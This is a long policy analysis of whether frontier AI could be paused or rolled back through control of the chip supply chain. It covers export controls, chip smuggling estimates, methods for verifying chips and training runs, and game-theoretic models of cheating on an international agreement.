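A state's influence over a step in the AI supply chain is hard to judge from factory locations alone. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and separates the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it does the work. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, only one of which is on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four positions, but its companies are linked to only one. Neither kind of link gives a government control by itself. The United States has influence well beyond its borders because foreign factories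 depend on American tools and software, and it used this influence to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

### The case for governing compute

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made what has become the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware, arguing that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies produce it. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need so much space and power. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and quantifiable because anyone can count them and multiply by their speed. Data, algorithms and skilled people have these properties to a lesser degree.

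*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) turns this case into a plan for a "Compute Pause Button". The plan combines eleven mechanisms, most first proposed by researchers at MIRI, each aimed at a chokepoint in the supply chain. Governments could set quotas for chip production, keep a global register of chips and require sellers to verify their customers' identities. Manufacturers could also build chips with built-in limits on how much training they can do and how large a cluster they can join. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

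The standard case is strongest for chips that have not yet left the factory. It deals less with whether the companies would cooperate, or with the chips and models that people already have. CFCs and chips differ most on these points.

### DuPont had a replacement to sell

Unlike DuPont, which could sell replacements for CFCs, Nvidia has no other product that does the same work as its advanced AI chips. If governments banned those chips, the company would lose most of its income.

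Its customers would also suffer more than refrigerator makers did, because CFCs were only a small part of refrigerator makers' costs. Epoch AI estimates that chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 per cent of spending at the leading AI companies for which it has figures. If the price of compute rose fivefold and a company kept buying the same amount, its total costs would more than triple. AI companies would therefore have strong reasons to side with the chip makers against any restriction.

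The other companies in the chain have more business outside AI. TSMC also makes processors for smartphones, and the memory companies supply phones, cars and games consoles. In 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up memory prices in all these markets, so other buyers would take some of the capacity, though probably at much lower prices. Governments might find these suppliers easier to persuade or compensate than Nvidia, and closing any one of their stages would be enough to stop AI chip production.

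A milder rule could give Nvidia a reason to cooperate. Suppose a treaty allowed only chips with built-in limits on training and required owners to retire the rest. Chip makers could then sell replacements for most of the world's AI chips, much as DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs. Nvidia has already adapted its products to regulation by selling a chip, the H20, designed for the Chinese market. Nobody has shown that such limits would withstand a determined owner with physical access to the chip, and the companies would also have to believe that the rule would last. But this seems the most promising way to give chip makers DuPont's incentives. It would work only for a halt, because a company that wants to sell new chips for running existing models would have no reason to support a general rollback.

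### Old chips keep working after production stops

Most uses of CFCs needed a constant supply. Spray cans released the gas as people used them, solvents evaporated, and leaky car air conditioners needed refilling. A sealed refrigerator could run for many years on its original charge, but a halt in production soon affected most users. AI chips are durable, and their owners can keep using them without Nvidia's permission.

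This stock is unusually young because the industry has grown rapidly. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled roughly every nine months. When sales have doubled at a steady rate for long enough, the total ever sold doubles at the same rate, so half of all the computing power sold would be less than nine months old.

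More generally, the share sold in the last *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/9). That gives 60 per cent for the past year and 84 per cent for the past two. Real sales have not grown so smoothly, but a direct measurement gives nearly the same result. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, so about 62 per cent of it was less than a year old.

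Suppose that every factory stopped making AI chips today and that each chip lasted exactly five years. About 95 per cent of the computing power would still be working after two years, 85 per cent after three and 61 per cent after four. The rest would be lost quickly in the fifth year, as the large recent generations of chips reached the five-year limit. In practice, some chips would fail earlier and others would last longer, so the decline would be less abrupt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that experts dispute how long AI chips last, but that many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

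Owners usually stop using a chip for frontier training because a better one has come out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If factories stopped making chips, no better ones would come out, and owners would have a strong reason to keep repairing the chips they had.

The existing stock of chips is also large. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit that measures AI chips against Nvidia's H100. Growth of 2.6-fold would bring the total to about 40 million by the end of the year. If connected, 1 per cent of that total, or about 400,000 H100 equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly three days at the speed the MIRI draft assumes. Stopping chip production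 would therefore not stop frontier training by itself. Governments would also have to control how owners use existing chips.

Stopping production would still limit how large future training runs could be and how many copies of a model people could run. If capacity instead kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost seven times its present size in two years.

### Copying a model uses almost no chips

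Every spray can needed its own CFCs, but people can copy an AI model without AI chips, which they need only to train and run it. Controlling compute therefore limits how much people can do with a model but not who has a copy.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, Elliot Stewart (2026) reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper models.

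The gap between those numbers further weakens the comparison with CFCs. A factory could not make the same refrigerator with a tenth of the refrigerant, but AI developers often find ways to get similar work from a much smaller model. Hardware shows the same trend. In Li's figures, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because running agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. If a government held the number of chips constant, AI use would grow more slowly, but people would still get more work out of each chip over time.

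### A fixed cap lets in stronger models each year

Better algorithms cause a similar problem for limits on training. Suppose producing some result takes 10²⁶ operations today, and a treaty bans runs above 10²⁴. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a permitted run could produce the result after log(100)/log(*g*) years. That is about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and two years if *g* is 10. The table also gives the time until the same result takes less than 10²² operations, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no monitoring.

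| Annual fall in the compute needed | Years until it fits under 10²⁴ | Years until it fits under 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Which row to use is uncertain. Carlsmith relied on an estimate by Ho and colleagues of a halving every eight months, or a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a plausible range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. That estimate dates from 2024, however, and MIRI later suggested that the true figure might be as high as 60-fold.

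Prices offer more recent evidence. According to Stewart, the cost of using a model with a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years. Cheaper hardware explains only a little of this, since Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows 1.3-fold a year. The causes of the remaining tenfold annual fall include better algorithms, but also smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, more efficient ways of serving customers and lower profit margins. The price figures therefore can't simply replace an estimate for training. They make it harder to believe that the training compute needed for a given level of performance is falling slowly, but they don't show that it is falling tenfold a year.

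Some 2025 models were close to the cap when they came out. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that nearly matched the frontier on its release in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the cap. If the compute needed to match a given model kept falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could match R1 under the cap about 15 months after its release. The draft would then already permit training a new model of that standard, under supervision.

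Regulators could lower the cap as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues allow for this. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise it whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than any previous model. They note that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without a full parliamentary vote. But the panel would act only after somebody had shown that the more efficient method worked, so at least one model would already have avoided the cap. A large safety margin would help. However, if the compute needed for a given score fell threefold each year, the cap would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years, and the rules would then affect small laboratories that are now exempt.

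A halt on research would add more time than moving the cap would. If it reduced the annual fall from threefold to 1.7-fold, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, every period would be twice as long, and the result in the example would stay above 10²⁴ for more than eight years. Nobody knows how much a halt on training alone would slow these gains, because researchers have never tried to improve AI under such limits.

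### What American export controls have achieved

For years the United States has tried to use the chip supply to hold back China, though not to halt AI. The block on sales of EUV machines to China dates to 2019, according to Tech Policy Press. In October 2022 the United States extended its controls to advanced AI chips. It tightened them in 2023 and restricted the H20 chip in April 2025.

The policy changed in August 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). In December it approved sales of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, for a 25 per cent share. A month later the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for such exports by default and began deciding applications case by case.

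Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Far fewer seem to have arrived. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for shipment to the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Chinese government, which wants its companies to use Chinese chips, had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports. By then it was apparently limiting the supply of H200s more than the US government was.

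China's own production remains small. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei reportedly produces 750,000 of its newest AI chips a year, which together have less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. Broadcom shipped more chips than that to Google in a single quarter. Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of all AI chips by number in 2025, but that count includes older models and doesn't adjust for how powerful each chip is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

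Chinese factories make these chips with older lithography machines, a wasteful process. ASML could still legally sell such machines to most of these factories, and Tech Policy Press reports that Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the next year. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would replace restrictions on particular companies with a countrywide ban. It would come too late to affect machines already delivered, so the problem of the installed base also arises one step further up the supply chain.

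Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Trade records suggest that one route runs through Malaysia. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices China recorded, the difference would buy between 21,000 and 40,000 servers. The gap matches the pattern of known smuggling cases, though gaps in trade data can have innocent causes.

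Enforcement has been slow. American investigators began looking in 2024 at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). No charges are public, and the Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Chinese developers could also rent American chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the department issued a rule in November 2026 to close this loophole and to require licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion.

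The controls have worked fairly well if their purpose is to keep the United States ahead. The smuggled chips come to about 4 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and the United States has kept a large lead in computing power. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that, even with the present level of smuggling, the controls make AI development much more expensive for China.

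A treaty that banned large clusters would need much better results. The 660,000 smuggled chips would be enough for more than 40,000 clusters of the size at which MIRI's draft begins to require monitoring. If their owners could connect them all, the chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. The Chinese government has little reason to help find such chips now but presumably would under a joint agreement, so the smuggling figures probably overstate how many a treaty would miss. The harder half of the question is also untested, because no government has yet asked TSMC or Nvidia to stop producing for everyone. Washington has only withheld chips from one customer while demand was booming everywhere else.

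Rhodium Group projects that if Washington enforced its controls strictly and withdrew the H200 licences, American compute would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use in 2027, up from 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's chip industry grew slowly but only 5 if it grew quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips from large American cloud providers, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5. Strict enforcement would make the biggest difference in the next year or two, and after that the ratio would depend increasingly on how many chips Chinese factories make.

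### Threatening to cut the supply

A country could also use the supply of chips to bargain for a treaty. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. It therefore recommends that the United States be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, to bring it into an agreement that restrains both countries.

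The earlier toy example shows how such a threat could work on a state that wants to win. That state valued racing on alone at 4, a joint halt at 3, a continuing race at 1 and stopping alone at −5, so it kept racing however much it trusted its rival. If the other side cuts off its chips for refusing a deal, and this lowers its payoff by 2, racing on is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) − 2, where *p* is the chance that the rival will stop. Stopping is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which makes it the better choice if *p* is above 80 per cent. A penalty of 1 or less would never make stopping the better choice, and even a penalty of 2 works only alongside good inspections.

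The threat also has to be conditional. If China expects to lose the chips whether or not it signs, the threat gives it no reason to sign. This is a serious difficulty, because many of the Americans who favour strict controls want them with or without an agreement. Rhodium Group describes a camp, including Anthropic, which holds that the United States can safely slow down only if China is slowed at the same time. China might reasonably conclude that the controls would outlast any agreement. Salib's approach requires an American government that is willing to promise real relief, such as access to rented chips or licences for the H200, and able to keep that promise after an election.

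It would also help if China still wanted the chips. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and that sales keep it dependent on American technology. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing has already accepted some of the drawbacks of doing without them. AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China limited numbers of chips no better than those it can make itself, to preserve a fixed lead. That would leave Washington with sales it could threaten to stop, but Salib expects China to reject a fixed lead.

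Ending chip exports would hurt China gradually, mainly by keeping its stock from growing, because the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working. If a country's stock stayed the same while the world's grew 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall by more than half in twelve months. Ending access to rented chips would take effect at once, though the November rule has already made that a much weaker threat. China could also retaliate. It controls roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply of rare earths, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, and it restricted their export in 2025.

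Equal limits on training might meet China's objection to second place better than a freeze on chips would. A freeze would preserve an American advantage in chips of at least six to one, while a cap such as MIRI's would hold both countries to the same size of training run. The United States would still have far more chips for running models, and whether China accepted this might depend on how much of AI's military value comes from running many copies.

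### What chips can control at each level

Chip makers can do almost nothing to help withdraw a model. A processor performs the same arithmetic whichever model it runs, and Nvidia has no part in a company's decision to retire a model from its own servers. Cloud companies have more influence because they choose what to host, but they are customers of the chip industry.

Chip controls would also do little to support bans on particular uses of AI. A shortage of chips would raise costs for hospitals as much as for the makers of nudification apps, and an image generator can run on a gaming computer. The controls could help only with uses that need a great deal of compute, such as mass surveillance that analyses millions of video streams at once.

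The supply chain matters most for a frontier halt. Leading models need thousands of chips in one place, and TSMC, ASML or the memory companies could prevent most of the growth in computing power if their governments required it. China has a separate supply chain, so it would have to agree to its own limits. Chips already sold would need supervision from the first day, and the cap on training computation would have to be lowered regularly. With those measures in place, the efficiency estimates suggest a delay of about one to eight years before a result that now takes 10²⁶ operations could be achieved with fewer than 10²⁴. Chip makers might accept a halt if it came with a market for restricted chips.

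For a general rollback, governments would have to end production and then either collect the existing chips from their owners or wait five years or more for them to wear out. The chip makers would have nothing left to sell and would unite in opposition. Governments would also have to decide what TSMC could keep making. A chemical company that gave up CFCs could switch to products that did little or no harm to the ozone layer. But the other main products of the most advanced chip factories are processors for phones and computers, which can also run small AI models.

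## Whether a rollback could be verified

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that under an AI safety pact, the United States and China would each have to be confident that the other was constrained too, but they would not have to trust each other. Inspectors could provide much of that confidence for some promises but almost none for others.

Scientists can check what governments report about CFCs by measuring the air, because some of the gas always escapes and stays there for decades. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, once common in foam-making, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, yet annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. A year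 later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019.

Detection took about six years but did not require inspectors to enter a factory. Copying a file releases nothing into the air. Training a model produces heat, but so does all other work in a data centre, so heat alone would not reveal training.

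### Four claims, from easiest to hardest

An agreement on AI might need inspectors to confirm any of four claims:

1. A country has declared all its AI chips.
2. Nobody is using them for a large new training run.
3. Nobody is running a particular model any more.
4. Nobody has kept a copy of that model.

Ruling out a training run is harder than counting chips, because inspectors have to find the chips before they can check what the chips are doing. Showing that no one is using a model is harder still, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Deletion is the hardest to confirm, because a stored copy of a model needs no AI chips and no power.

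The order also reflects how large a breach must be to matter. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so its inspectors can tolerate losing track of a few grams. A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs thousands of H100s to finish within a year, so inspectors could miss a few dozen chips and still detect the run. Some of the strongest open-weight models run on between seven and 18 H100s, so inspectors checking that nobody was running them would have to find almost every cluster of that size. A claim that a model had been deleted would be false if even one forgotten hard drive still held a copy.

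A frontier halt needs only the checks on chips and training. A general rollback would need all four, unless governments removed so many chips that the surviving copies were useless.

### Finding the chips

New AI chips would be easier to track than existing ones. Two MIRI researchers, Scher and Thiergart, count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Because sales are growing fast, chips made before this tracking began would provide less than half of the world's AI computing power within a year. But those older chips would be no less powerful than before, so inspectors would still have to find them.

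*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had used public records to identify the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, but had located the data centres of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace the owners of much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips without a known owner. If connected, those chips would be more than enough for a frontier training run. They are probably scattered among many buyers, but inspectors could not confirm that from sales records.

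Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the chip speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty.

| H100s at one site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 12 days |
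| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations, because a site too small for them to spot would need years to reach it. They would be much less useful for enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in less than two weeks.

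Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike offices, data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and most are not used to train frontier models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Inspectors can use the readings to decide where to look, but someone still has to go inside to check what a site is being used for.

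These estimates assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a state trying to deceive inspectors might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Once inside, inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were missing, a check of 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Finding a shortfall of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. Inspectors could then use cameras and guarded exits to confirm that the chips stayed where they were. American and Soviet inspectors similarly watched the gates of each other's missile factories. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections within a year if they agreed to give each other access.

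Several dozen servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them coded messages and timing the replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that the servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method gives only a rough position and doesn't show what the chip is computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their identifying keys well enough for a treaty between major powers.

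### Checking what the chips are doing

Switching chips off is the surest way to show that nobody is training on them, but it also stops every permitted use. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to tell training from other work.

One way to verify a rollback is to have data centres log their computing jobs and save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training on other computers, and if they got the same weights, they could be fairly sure the job had happened as declared. They would then add up the verified jobs and check whether the remaining computing time was enough for a banned training run.

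Inspectors would have little margin for error. In a month, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit, inspectors would have to account for 96 per cent of that total at every site of this size. Even honest records may not account for that much, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a job that needs 10²⁵ operations uses 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the difference is five times the limit.

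Another approach limits the connections between chips. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the cables and cameras without reading the owner's code. A group of 128 H100s would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only three months to perform 10²⁴. The method suits a treaty that bans only the largest runs, but MIRI's stricter limit would require smaller groups or additional checks.

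Ansari is less confident in such limits, because developers are learning to train models over ordinary internet connections. They have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, though frontier models are far larger. Slow connections might also prevent permitted work with images and video.

Software can try to recognise training from power use and network traffic. One set of programs did so with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but the data centres' owners were cooperating. If a program wrongly flagged 5 per cent of permitted jobs, inspectors would get 50 false alarms for every 1,000 permitted jobs they monitored.

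In the longer term, manufacturers could build tamper-resistant counters into chips that record how much computing the chips do. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to convince a foreign government. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years for them to spread widely. A programme that began now would therefore cover most chips between 2032 and 2034. If a treaty stopped chip production, the new chips would never replace the old ones. Scher and Thiergart instead suggest fitting existing chips with a monitoring processor in a sealed case, which might take two to three years.

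| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Who received new chips | What the chips compute | Trade data now, a full register in about a year |
| Satellites and power data | Where large data centres are | Small sites, or the type of computing | Now |
| On-site inspection | That declared chips are present | Whether other sites exist | Now, with access |
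| Limited connections | That a group cannot join a large run | What the group does on its own | Within about a year |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | What it computes | 2 to 4 years |
| Repeating parts of a job | That a declared job took place | What undeclared chips did | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure counters in chips | How much computing took place | Its purpose | 5 to 8 years for wide use |

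Human sources could fill some of the gaps. Scher and Thiergart recommend asylum for whistleblowers and the right to interview AI researchers in neutral countries, neither of which needs new technology.

Researchers differ more in tone than in substance about whether all this would be enough. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they reviewed need years of development, but that broad access for inspectors can often make up for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative advances, although some would require major investment. Both judgements depend on governments letting inspectors in, which no government has tried yet. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act has no independent way to check the training figures that developers report.

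### Models that already exist

When a company withdraws a model from sale, its customers notice at once, but they cannot tell whether the company still uses it internally or whether a government has a copy. To confirm that nobody is using a model, inspectors would need to know about every copy that could be running.

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising solution is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centres from the start and monitor everything that leaves. Inspectors could then check whether anyone was running the model there by looking for its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights. A match would show that a chip was running that exact model, but a mismatch would prove little, because any further training changes the fingerprint. The H100's secure mode for such checks also works on only one chip at a time, according to Ansari and to Scher and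 Thiergart, and large models need several.

Another idea is to keep one small part of a model, such as a single layer, on a supervised central computer, so that nobody could run the model without contacting that computer. Scher and Thiergart call this speculative, and it would work only if nobody could reproduce the missing part.

None of these methods helps with an open-weight model, whose copies are already beyond anyone's control. Inspectors also cannot confirm the deletion of a model the way they confirmed the destruction of declared chemical weapons. For a closed model, they could check the storage systems, read the access logs and question staff, which might give them reasonable confidence if the weights had never left a monitored site. For any other model, they would have to trust the owner or control the chips needed to run it.

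### What inspections give away

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why states manage to limit some weapons and not others, and consider two features of the technology. If its military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely to detect a violation. If it is also part of many other military and economic activities, a close examination exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Limits are hardest to agree on when both are true.

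Missile silos were relatively easy to verify, because American and Soviet satellites could count them and nobody used them for anything else. AI is close to the worst case, because the same chip can help a doctor read a scan or an army choose a target, and one data centre may serve banks, hospitals and defence ministries at once. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) finds that critics of nuclear-style controls on AI often raise similar objections.

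If an agreement banned every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors would not need to tell military AI from civilian AI. But the ban would also stop harmless projects, and inspectors would still have to enter data centres that hold other people's secrets.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), an earlier paper by Vaynman and Andrew Coe, argues that monitoring must be open enough to prove compliance, but not so open that it makes a country easier to attack. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. Iraq in the 1990s is one of their cases. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections there as cover for its own spying.

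The most effective inspections for AI would also reveal the most about the sites inspected. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "WLI", under which inspectors would work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine their digital records. It likens secretly training a model under these conditions to taking off from a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems plausible, but these inspections would increase the risk of leaked methods that Carlsmith describes. Knowing where a rival's data centres are would also help in planning an attack on them.

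Governments could reduce what inspectors learn by housing AI chips away from military bases and ordinary computing. The two sides could also jointly build an automated inspector to examine sensitive code and report only whether it complied. Scher and Thiergart think this might take one to four years and would depend on AI systems that both sides could trust. In general, the discreet methods still need development, so the ones available now are intrusive.

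That is a reason to start work on verification before an agreement is in sight. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, calls for research on verification that both countries can trust. It does not claim to have found an arrangement that both governments would accept. The Washington think tank IFP has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. IFP noted that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had called in July 2026 for the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

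### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Verification that works when an agreement begins may not work two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

Suppose the country that is behind secretly resumes AI development. It advances quickly at first by learning from the leader's work, then slows as the gap closes and there is less to copy. It catches up in 12 months, which is how long the leader has to discover the secret programme and restart its own. A programme that begins a year into the pause has more chips and catches up in 8.6 months. One that begins after two years needs 5.7 months, even though neither country's known AI has changed.

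Gan then asks whether both countries would still choose to cooperate. In the example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each, an open race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover secret programmes at an average rate of *m* a month, a cheat escapes notice for *w* months with probability e^(−*mw*). Cheating is therefore worth 3.2e^(−*mw*) + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) on average. For this to be no more than 2.5, e^(−*mw*) must be at most 1.5/2.2, or about 68 per cent, so *mw* must be at least 0.383.

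Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, cheating is deterred only if the leader has at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

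| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

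Each row changes only one thing, so the gains from safety research and cheaper monitoring can't be added together. Shared safety research helps by making cooperation less risky and so more valuable. Month 31.8 is also the latest possible date in the example, because by then too little of the pause is left for a cheater to catch up. Doing both would therefore not move the date any later.

The exact months deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, took the 12-month catch-up time from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that inspectors never raise false alarms. The main example also fixes the leader's own opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If that opportunity also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation may end in month 12.4. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the scenario behind the model, cooperation holds only from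 month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates, and it suggests that the agreement should also stop the installation of new chips. A party that cheated late would then have no more computing power than one that cheated early, and in the model the time to respond would stop shrinking. Better algorithms discovered during the pause could still shorten it.

Deterring cheating also takes less monitoring than reliably stopping it. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require an *m* of about 0.19 and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Governments that believed a single successful cheat could be catastrophic might find 32 per cent far too low.

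A general rollback would leave much less time to respond to cheating. During a pause, a country that cheats has to do new research, but after a rollback, a country that had kept a copy of a model it was supposed to delete would only have to load it onto enough chips. If that took a week, the same formula would require about 50 times as much monitoring as at the start of Gan's pause, and about 30 times the most that either country would pay for. Removing the chips as well would leave more time to respond, because the country would first have to obtain new ones.

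## What would be lost: economic dependence and substitutes

Of the six conditions, only low dependence held at least partly in all four successful rollbacks, often because there was a good substitute. Refrigerator makers could give up CFCs because another gas would keep refrigerators cold. Someone who loses one AI chatbot can switch to another, but an economy that gave up all of them would have to find other ways to do the work.

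People depend on AI in two ways. Users rely on existing services, such as ChatGPT. Investors, chip makers and builders rely on continued spending on data centres, which is based on the expectation that demand for AI will keep growing. A halt to frontier AI development would leave the services running but could cut the spending quickly.

### How far people rely on AI services

OpenAI passed 1 billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The subscriber count was double the figure OpenAI gave in February, but the earlier figure left out business customers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts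 business customers at more than 9 million in February, so the real increase was nearer 70 per cent.

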